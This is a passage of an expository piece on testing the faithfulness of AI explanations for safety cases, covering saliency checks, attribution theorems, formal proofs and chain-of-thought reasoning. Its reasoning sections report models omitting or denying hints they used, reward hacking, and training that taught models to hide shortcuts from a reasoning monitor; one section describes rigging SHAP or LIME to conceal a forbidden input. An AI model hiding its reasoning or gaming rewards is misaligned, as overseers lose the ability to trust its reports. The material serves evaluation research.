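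The test is still useful for ruling out methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applied it to its own new method and found a rank correlation of about 1.00 between one version's maps before and after the last three layers were randomised. An engineer shouldn't use those maps to investigate what these layers do. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapted both original tests to networks that draw boxes, like the runway detector.

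Passing the weight-change test is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. A method that turned a perfectly faithful map upside down would pass, because its output would change whenever the weights changed, but it would point to the wrong pixels. Engineers can also alter the input in a way that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged and check whether the explanation stays unchanged too. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes this second check in a review of evaluation methods.

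### Removing the inputs that matter

A stricter test checks whether the highlighted inputs are important. The simplest version erases the highest-ranked pixels and measures how far the network's accuracy falls. But an image full of blank patches is unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy may fall for that reason alone.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of test images correctly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images with the same share of pixels blanked out reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still in the images, and accuracy had fallen mainly because the original network was not trained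 on images like these.

The team built retraining into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each version, and measure their accuracy.
4. Compare the result with the accuracy after removing the same number of pixels at random.

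If a method ranks pixels well, removing the highest-ranked ones should make accuracy fall faster than removing pixels at random. On three image collections, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random. Gradients had passed the randomisation test, so a method can depend on the trained weights and still be poor at finding the pixels that matter. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the scores from 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better than random.

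ROAR has a serious drawback for safety work because it measures the accuracy of a retrained network rather than the one the engineer wants to certify. Suppose a runway detector relies on the approach lights and a faithful map marks them. If engineers erase the lights and retrain, the new network can learn to use the painted stripes instead. Accuracy would then barely fall, and ROAR would rate the faithful map as poor. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model changes and that accuracy may not drop until every redundant input is removed, which is why they remove pixels in several steps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found a persistent bias towards blurriness in the scores, so a method may rank well partly because its maps are blurry.

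Engineers can avoid retraining a model to test its explanations if they prepare for the test during the original training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the inputs, and if the model was trained on changes of that kind. For example, the developers of a runway detector could hide random patches in their training images. Later they could hide the approach lights and test the same network that will fly, without the blank patch itself disrupting the output.

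### Planting a known cause

All of these tests have to work without a right answer, because nobody knows what the network relies on. An engineer can supply one by building a task with a known cause.

Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR itself on generated data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as inputs were removed, which made the worst ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless inputs were gone and then dropped, as it should.

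*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained more than one object, such as a digit and a geometric shape, with only one of them determining the label. Saliency maps correctly highlighted the digit for a network trained to name digits and the shape for one trained to name shapes. Guided backpropagation also passed, although it had failed the original randomisation test. One likely reason is that a photograph of a single bird contains little else to highlight, so a correct map and a map of edges look alike. The paper concludes that the randomisation test depends on the data, so engineers should run it on images like their own.

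To test explanations of a runway detector, engineers could add a small grey square to every training image that contains a runway and to no others. They would then have to confirm that the network uses the square, for example by showing that it reports a runway when the square appears on a picture of a road and misses real runways that lack the square. Once they have confirmed this, they know that a faithful map should highlight the square, and they can measure how often a method ranks it first, such as in 95 of 100 images.

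A method that detects the square may still miss subtler shortcuts. A network might rely on the overall brightness of the picture or on the runway's usual position near the middle, and neither has a location that a saliency map could mark. The network with the square is also a different network from the one that will go into service.

### Why the measures contradict each other

Different tests of the same explanation can give opposite answers even when engineers apply them correctly. Two common measures are *sufficiency*, which is how little the output falls when only the highlighted inputs remain, and *comprehensiveness*, which is how much it falls when the highlighted inputs are removed. Suppose a fire alarm has four sensors, all of them on, and sounds if A and B are both on or if C and D are both on. One explanation highlights A and B, and another highlights A and C. The first does well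 on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because the alarm sounds with only A and B and also without them. The second gets the opposite results, because the alarm is silent with only A and C and also without them.

| Explanation | Keep only these sensors | Remove these sensors | Better on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Alarm still sounds | Alarm still sounds, because of C and D | Sufficiency |
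| A and C | Alarm stops | Alarm stops | Comprehensiveness |

Both measurements are exact, but they rank the explanations in opposite order. A and B are enough to reproduce the alarm, while switching off A and C stops it.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between these two measures, and between each of them and infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that occurs. They trace the disagreements to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that these choices have to be justified by how the explanation will be used. In a safety case, the developer should therefore name the measure and justify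 it before reporting the score, or a reader may suspect that the developer tried several measures and kept the one with the best result.

Different explanation methods can also give conflicting results. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which SHAP, gradients and LIME gave substantially different attributions for the same model, and practitioners had no reliable way to choose between them. LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs near one input and uses the weights as scores.

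*GRANITE* (2026) describes two main sources of disagreement. One is how methods treat interactions. For the both-sensors alarm, a method that removes one sensor at a time gives each a score of 1, because removing either stops the alarm, while SHAP gives each ½. The other is correlated inputs, because methods differ in whether they credit an input for information it shares with another. *GRANITE* reduces both by dividing the range of inputs into regions where interactions or correlations matter less, and explaining each region separately.

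Explanations can also disagree by chance, because some methods sample at random. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's scores for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. An engineer should run each method several times before concluding that two methods disagree.

A majority vote among explanation methods wouldn't show whether an explanation is faithful, since several methods can share a flaw. Disagreement between explanations doesn't always mean that one is wrong, either. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* found that models with the same predictions can get different SHAP scores. Two runway detectors, for example, can agree on every test image while relying on different cues, and their explanations should then differ. Some researchers would still call SHAP unfaithful for giving different scores, because they assume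 that models with identical predictions reason identically.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that it is unrealistic to expect perfect faithfulness from any explanation simpler than the model. They propose grading faithfulness by task and by region of the input space, which fits how engineers already divide an operational design domain. Suppose a saliency method correctly predicts the effect of erasing part of an image for 97 of 100 daylight images but only 60 of 100 night images. The developer could cite its maps as evidence about daylight approaches but would need other evidence for night approaches.

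### The impossibility theorem

Some explanation methods have a limit that better software can't remove. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs. It is *linear* if, for any model that sums a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and many users regard them as more reliable for that reason.

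In an invented example, a model uses a pump's temperature to estimate its risk of failure. The risk score is 0.1 at the baseline of 20°C and 0.5 at the pump's current temperature of 80°C. Because temperature is the only input, its attribution must be 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to satisfy completeness.

That number could come from very different models. In one, the score climbs steadily with temperature, so cooling the pump slightly would lower it. In another, the score reaches a peak of 0.6 at 70°C and is falling at 80°C, so cooling the pump slightly would raise it. An operator who sees only the 0.4 can't tell which model is in use.

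The theorem generalises this. An engineer wants to know which of two ways a model responds to small changes in one input, for example whether its output rises or falls. The engineer follows some rule that uses only the attribution scores. Let *p* be the rule's probability of a correct answer when the output rises, and *q* its probability when the output falls, each for the least favourable model of that type. Then

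*p* + *q* ≤ 1.

Flipping a coin instead of using the scores gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Plain gradients are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that they can detect whether an output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes the engineer cares about, as 20°C was in the pump example.
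- The model could come from a family flexible enough to bend freely outside that range. Neural networks of moderate size qualify, but linear models don't.
- The engineer has no other information about the model or how it was trained.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the methods may do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they varied one input by up to 10% of its range and compared the network's response with what the scores implied. They used the scores for two tasks, predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and predicting whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but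 no method did much better than guessing on images.

The image result matters less for safety work than it may appear, because it concerns single pixels and an engineer usually wants to know about a region, such as the approach lights. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, that scores for separate inputs fail even on very simple functions if the inputs are correlated. It also shows that scores for groups of inputs can avoid the problem.

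Recent experiments also find that the direction of an effect is especially hard to identify. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of altering those features. In one of its two set-ups, the scores had a modest rank correlation with the size of the effects (0.26) and essentially none with their direction (−0.05). The weights of a simple linear classifier correlated better with direction (0.41). *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared explanations across sets of similarly accurate models and found that neither SHAP nor LIME always gets the direction of change right.

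One popular check, adding up the scores and comparing the total with the change in output, can't reveal any of this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that complete methods pass this check trivially, so SHAP would pass it for both pump models.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model many times to answer it. They calculate how many runs this takes for a model whose output never changes by more than its input does. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a change of up to 5% in one input can move the output by more than 1%. Under their formula, the chance of detecting such sensitivity with *n* random trials is 1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ, or 92% after five trials. For ten inputs that vary together, reaching 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials, and this number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Direct testing is therefore practical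 for a specific question about a few regions of an image, but not for every combination of pixels.

### Attributions that look harmless by design

A dishonest developer could exploit the same weakness. The proof of the theorem shows that, for almost any behaviour near a given input and any attribution score, some model has both. A model could therefore depend heavily on a feature that a regulator has forbidden even though that feature's attribution score is zero.

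A developer can also manipulate explanations from methods that test a model on artificial inputs. SHAP and LIME often mix real values with substitutes, which produces combinations that never occur in practice. The developer can add a component that detects such combinations and sends them to a harmless model, while real cases go to the model that uses the forbidden input. The explanation then describes the harmless model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a related experiment in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to copy another model's predictions while giving different attention-based explanations.

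An assessor needs to run the model on realistic inputs that the supplier didn't choose, and to inspect the surrounding software for hidden switches. The assessor shouldn't rely on attribution scores that the supplier computed.

### Explanations with a logical guarantee

Some explanations carry a proof. Let *f* be the model and *x* the input. A set *S* of inputs is *sufficient* if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ that agrees with *x* on all the inputs in *S*.

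As long as the inputs in *S* keep their present values, changing the other inputs cannot change the output. The set is *minimal* if dropping any one input breaks this guarantee. Like the sufficient explanations used in accident analysis, these sets distinguish the both-sensors alarm from the either-sensor alarm, which Shapley values do not.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) uses this definition to criticise Shapley values. Its main example has four on/off inputs and could represent a warning light. The light comes on when exactly one of three sensors reports a fault and a maintenance switch is off. At the moment, no sensor reports a fault, the switch is off and the light is off.

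The three sensor readings are the only minimal sufficient set. If none of them reports a fault, the light stays off whatever the switch position, so the switch is irrelevant to this output. Yet the switch has the largest Shapley value, 0.172, while each sensor has −0.120.

This happens because the calculation averages over all 16 combinations of the inputs, three of which turn the light on. Those three are all among the eight combinations in which the switch is off. Knowing that the switch is off therefore raises the average from 3/16 to 3/8, and the switch gets credit for what it does in other combinations.

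Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on/off inputs. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant input outscored a relevant one for at least one combination of inputs. They conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. The 61.7% figure sounds worse than it is, because the problem occurred in only about 10% of cases (105,000 of roughly a million) when each combination of inputs is counted separately. Most of these functions are also unlike anything an engineer would build. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) acknowledges that such exhaustive searches don't scale beyond a few inputs.

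It is safer for an engineer to read a Shapley value as a measure of how an input shifts an average than as evidence that the input mattered in this case. The critics have since looked for ways to correct SHAP scores. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a 2024 paper on this by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva.

### How far the proofs scale

For images, a guarantee can rarely cover every possible value of the other inputs, because someone could repaint the rest of the picture to show anything. Researchers therefore limit how far each pixel may change. Even then, the software has to solve NP-complete problems, for which no known method is fast in every case. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the work by first finding a sufficient set for a simplified network, built so that the set is also sufficient for the original. The method then refines the simplified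 network to shrink the set.

Older software tests pixels one at a time, because two pixels that are safe to release separately may not be safe to release together. In the either-sensor alarm, for example, either sensor can switch off without stopping the alarm, but both can't. *FAME* (2026), by Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, some of whom work for Airbus, instead calculates an upper limit on the combined effect of a whole group of pixels. If that limit is too small to change the answer, FAME can release the entire group at once.

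The team compared an earlier program, VERIX+, with a combination that runs FAME first and then VERIX+ to finish. They tested both on small networks that recognise handwritten digits or ten kinds of traffic sign.

| Network | VERIX+ alone | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 inputs, 14 seconds | 224 inputs, 14 seconds |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 inputs, 57 seconds | 114 inputs, 34 seconds |
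| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 inputs, 56 seconds | 333 inputs, 9 seconds |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 inputs, 185 seconds | 322 inputs, 138 seconds |

The combination took less time in three cases and about the same in the fourth, but its explanation was larger for one of the traffic-sign networks. On the last network, FAME's first pass took 7.4 seconds and reduced the explanation to 322 inputs, so most of the remaining time went into trying to shrink it further.

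The networks are tiny by current standards. The first has about 8,000 weights, and its explanations still fix 224 of the image's 784 pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first guaranteed explanations for a small residual network, a deeper design that classifies 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) reports results for a network with about 690,000 weights, but its guarantee covers only the boundary between the model's answer and one chosen alternative. The paper identifies the computation needed for the underlying proofs as a key obstacle for deep networks and large images. Detectors that work on full camera images typically have millions of weights.

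The guarantee also covers only small changes to the pixels. In the digit experiments, each pixel could change by at most 5% of its brightness range, and in the traffic sign experiments by 1%. Suppose engineers obtained such a guarantee for one picture of a runway, and the approach lights lay outside the sufficient set. They would know that slightly dimmer lights could not change the detector's answer in that picture, even if every other pixel outside the set also changed slightly. They would not know what happens when the lights are off, because that changes the pixels by far more than 5%, and the limits that FAME calculates become looser as the permitted change grows. To find out, they would have to erase the lights from many pictures and run the detector on them, which tests the larger change but only for those pictures.

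## Can a model's own written reasoning serve as the explanation?

Language models typically have billions of weights, far too many for proofs of the kind FAME produces. But they can write out reasons for their output in ordinary sentences, and some driving systems built on them do this. The driving model that Priyadershi and colleagues tested states an action, its target and a reason as part of its normal output. In aviation, the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial intends its cockpit assistant to let pilots trace its reasoning, according to AVweb.

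Researchers call a model's written reasoning a *chain of thought*. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm, a model might write that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, so the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. A reader can check every line, and models often answer more accurately when they work this way. However, the text may not accurately describe the computation that produced the answer, even though readers can easily assume it does. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model classified 1,000 recent papers that use the technique and labeled 21.7% as having methods or safety arguments that would fail if the text misdescribed the computation. Among papers on autonomous robots, where the team added further checks, the count was 14 of 37.

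### How the text and the computation can differ

A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including the reasoning. The written steps can therefore influence the answer, which a saliency map calculated afterwards cannot do. But the earlier text also includes the question, and the model may get from the question to the answer without using the steps. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a direct shortcut around the reasoning. In that case, the reasoning may look right and agree with the answer even though it did not produce it.

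The text also has to present steps one at a time, while the network computes along many paths at once. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path did the addition, and another used something like a lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, which it had probably learned from how people explain addition.

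Sometimes a model's written reasoning visibly differs from how it reached its answer. A model may write that the third side of a triangle is 16 cm, use 13 cm two lines later, and arrive at the correct answer of 30 cm. Following the written steps would give 33 cm, so the 13 must have come from somewhere other than those steps.

The same gap could mislead engineers after an accident. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist, classifies the cyclist as a road sign, and writes that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the text would look for a fault in detection, when the fault was in classification.

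### The hint experiments

Tracing the inside of a large model takes a lot of work, so most researchers instead introduce a known influence on the model's answer and check whether its written reasoning mentions it. An engineer could similarly add a grey square to a runway detector's training images. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for the next question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the wrong answers.

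Since those models were released, developers have used reinforcement learning to produce *reasoning models*, which write at length before they answer. Chen and colleagues tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding six kinds of hint to exam questions. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports their main result, which was that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

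Young then ran a similar experiment on 12 models whose weights are public:

1. Ask each model 498 multiple-choice questions and record its answers.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Have another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint.

The five kinds of hint that added text produced 10,276 switches. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. This rate varied greatly with the type of hint but was almost unrelated to model size.

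| What the hint claims | Switches in which the reasoning acknowledges it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here against 39% in the earlier study, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference. A second judging method, which began with a keyword search, raised the overall rate to 82.6% and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. But reasoning can mention the professor without showing that the answer depends on the professor's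 opinion. An engineer shouldn't take a published rate as a specification for a model, but both methods found that a substantial share of the reasoning left out something that had changed the answer.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports progress. DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training.

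Omissions may also be most common where engineers least expect them, when the omitted information is helpful. Young cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the pattern carries over to landing systems, a system's reasoning might not mention the approach lights, which help on most landings, until a landing when they are off. Some reasoning is false as well as incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which models wrote that they saw no hint in a question while using the hint to answer it.

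The final answer an operator sees can be even less informative than the model's written reasoning. Reasoning models usually write a long working text and then a short final answer, and Young searched both for words related to the hint. These words appeared on average in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An aircraft or car that records only the displayed message would therefore lose much of what an investigator could use.

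### What happened when Google penalised the reasoning

If a model's written reasoning leaves things out, a developer might try to train the model to improve it. Google has published evidence of how this can go wrong, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) and the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work otherwise. Developers can penalise these shortcuts. In one small training run that was not part of any production model, Google accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning too. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no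 longer mentioning it, and the score is the same either way.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that, over the run, the vocabulary of shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts taken without any mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% increase means 26% more shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. An engineer who monitored the run by reading the reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming less common.

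In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty was the cause, although two runs are a small sample. Barez and colleagues cite a similar result from Baker and colleagues. When the reward depended partly on a monitor that read the reasoning, models learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing the bad behaviour.

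Training an explanation to look good can therefore make it less faithful, even without a penalty. A supplier that trained a cockpit assistant on pilots' ratings of its reasons would reward plausible reasons, whether or not they were faithful. Chua and Evans found some evidence that training on scores from a model of human preferences makes reasoning less faithful. Google gives its accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

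### When the model needs the text

Several researchers think the hint experiments make written reasoning look less faithful than it is. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can list everything that affected an answer. They ran the hint test on three small models, and it classified at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. When they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many set-ups and 60% of the time in one, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it left out the hint.

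The researchers also had the models write their reasoning many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts hardly helped for hints in data tags or visual marks. An engineer investigating a fault can also generate the reasoning repeatedly. A pilot sees only one version, and if it leaves out the factor that decided the output, knowing whether to call it incomplete or unfaithful is of little use.

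A stronger defence is that difficult tasks may require written reasoning. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before each piece of text, so it may be unable to complete a long calculation unless it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether difficulty makes the written steps necessary. They took correct answers with several steps of reasoning, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the model then reached a wrong answer, they counted the error as having spread.

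For Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, errors spread in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems. The model's accuracy without interference fell in the same order, from 86.5% to 74.8% to 57.9%. The arithmetic questions had been altered differently from the others, so Jia and Mu also compared easy and hard arithmetic using the same kind of alteration. Altered numbers led to wrong answers 16 times as often in the hard arithmetic.

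By this measure, the reason a driving system writes for braking in front of a pedestrian may contribute little to the decision, because a trained network can make that decision without writing anything. A comparison of fuel, weather and runway length at five diversion airports is more likely to depend on the written reasoning. When the model works through the calculation in the text, a reader has a real chance of finding a mistake in it.

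The evidence on difficulty is mixed. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning became more common as tasks got harder, and rose sharply on material unlike the training data. The two results can both be true, because written reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer may still omit or misstate other things that affected that answer. The sharp rise on unfamiliar material is a problem for safety engineers, who most want an explanation when a system has left its operational design domain.

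### What an engineer could check

The simplest check is whether the system wrote its reasoning before or after it chose its action. Text written afterwards can't have contributed to the choice.

If a model writes its reason before it chooses an action, an engineer can alter the reason and see whether the action changes. Suppose a driving model writes that a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb and then plans to brake. The engineer changes the text to say that the kerb is empty, keeps the camera image the same and lets the model continue. If the car still brakes in 190 of 200 such scenes, the written reason has little influence on the braking. That may be desirable, because the car is responding to the pedestrian rather than the text, but it makes the text poor evidence of why the car brakes.

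Edited text, like blanked-out pixels, can disrupt a model just because it is unfamiliar, as Barez and colleagues point out. The check therefore needs a control: rewording the reason without changing its meaning should not change the action. Engineers also have to distinguish text that the model ignored from errors that it corrected, since a correction shows that the model used the text. This distinction is hard to judge. In Jia and Mu's experiment, the share of harmless alterations classified as ignored ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions given to the language model that classified them.

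Altering the text tests what *Faithfulness as Information Flow* calls necessity. The paper also requires sufficiency, meaning that the text determines the answer, and completeness, meaning that the text captures everything in the input that bears on the answer. An engineer could test sufficiency by blocking the model's access to the original input after it has written its reasons and checking whether it still chooses the same action. To test completeness, the engineer could plant cues known to change the action and count how often the text reports them. A low count shows that the text leaves out things that affect the action, but a high count is evidence only about the planted cues.

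The supplier should also disclose whether any part of training scored the written reasoning, even by accident. If it did, the engineer can compare versions of the model from before and after that training. If the later version's reasoning mentions a fault less often, that is an improvement only if the fault has also become rarer in the system's actions.

None of these checks would reliably reveal a shortcut that never appears in the text. Barez and colleagues think that finding one requires examining the network's internal activity, with methods that still take a lot of resources and are hard to apply to long reasoning. A safety case therefore shouldn't treat a factor's absence from the written reasoning as evidence that the model ignores it. To show that a car brakes for pedestrians whatever they are wearing, an engineer should change the pedestrians' clothes in several hundred scenes and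 measure the braking.

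## Do explanations help engineers find faults before a system is used?

Explanations sometimes help engineers find faults before a system is used. In a well-known case, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two image classifiers trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both scored well at recognizing horses.

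The team drew heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature attribution method that passes a model's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels. The neural network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider, but the older classifier's marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed these tags, which were distinctive of the horse pictures.

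A heatmap can misrepresent how a classifier reached its answer, so the team checked this one by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" answer and left the neural network's almost unchanged. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These two edits would be convincing evidence that the older classifier relied on the tag even without the heatmap, which the team used to decide where to cut.

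Researchers call this kind of fault a *Clever Hans* effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioner's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test images often contain the same misleading cues as the training images, so ordinary testing tends to miss such faults.

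The neural network had a fault too. Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through heatmaps one by one for all 20 classes of object without seeing anything wrong. They then used software to sort the same heatmaps, and the aeroplane pictures fell into several distinct groups. In one group, the network was responding to the padding that engineers add at the edges of a picture to make it square. Around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky. Changing how the padding was made strongly affected the network's answers.

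### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

In medicine, a test rather than an explanation gave warning of a fault in models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Dozens of studies proposed such models during the pandemic. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built a representative model, made hundreds of variants of it and used them to classify thousands of X-rays. Performance dropped on datasets that the models had not seen, which suggested that they had learned shortcuts. The researchers then looked for these shortcuts and found that they included irrelevant marks on the images. The Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked, reported that the models relied on such shortcuts instead of signs of disease.

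Marks like these can predict a diagnosis if most of the COVID-19 images come from one hospital and most of the others from another. A model can then do well by recognising the hospital.

In both cases the explanation helped to locate a fault, and other evidence confirmed that the fault was real. But these are published successes, so they don't show how often people look at an explanation of a faulty model and notice nothing wrong.

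### Planted faults and uninformed reviewers

To measure whether explanations help engineers find faults, researchers have to know where the faults are. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues therefore introduced the faults themselves. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

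They confirmed each fault by adding the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If the network then reassigned more than 85% of these images to the class with the signal, they counted it as faulty. They counted a network as sound if this share was below 10% for every signal and class.

The team then compared saliency maps with a reference map that marks only the planted signal, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For the faulty hand network, plain-gradient maps of tagged images scored 0.65, so an engineer who suspected the tag would have seen it highlighted. But the sound network's maps of the same images scored 0.56, even though that network ignored the tag. On the dog photographs, the sound network's maps scored slightly higher than the faulty network's, at 0.76 against 0.71.

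Guided backpropagation, whose maps resemble the output of an edge detector, scored highest on the faulty hand network (0.81) but also gave the worst false alarms on the sound one (0.61). A printed tag has sharp edges, so a method that mostly finds edges will highlight it for either network. *Feature salience* (2026) claims more generally in its title that explanations are driven by how salient a feature is, not by how informative it is for the task. Background blur has no sharp edges, and all the attribution methods did poorly on it even when the researchers knew what to look for.

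An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may also be looking at images without one, where a map can't highlight it.

The second half of the study involved 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned a random half of them that the model might rely on spurious signals. Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

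- saliency maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image
- scores from TCAV, which measures how strongly the output depends on a concept that the user defines, such as stripes
- the most influential training images, found with influence functions

The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
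|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. TCAV can measure a concept only after someone names it, so it is a tool for checking a suspected fault.

The explanations gave some help to people who had no warning. Those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 and the sound model a 4, while those who saw only predictions gave both models a 4. But a 3 means "unsure", and an unsure reviewer may not stop a release. The ratings are also noisy. People who had a warning but no explanation rated the faulty model higher than the sound one.

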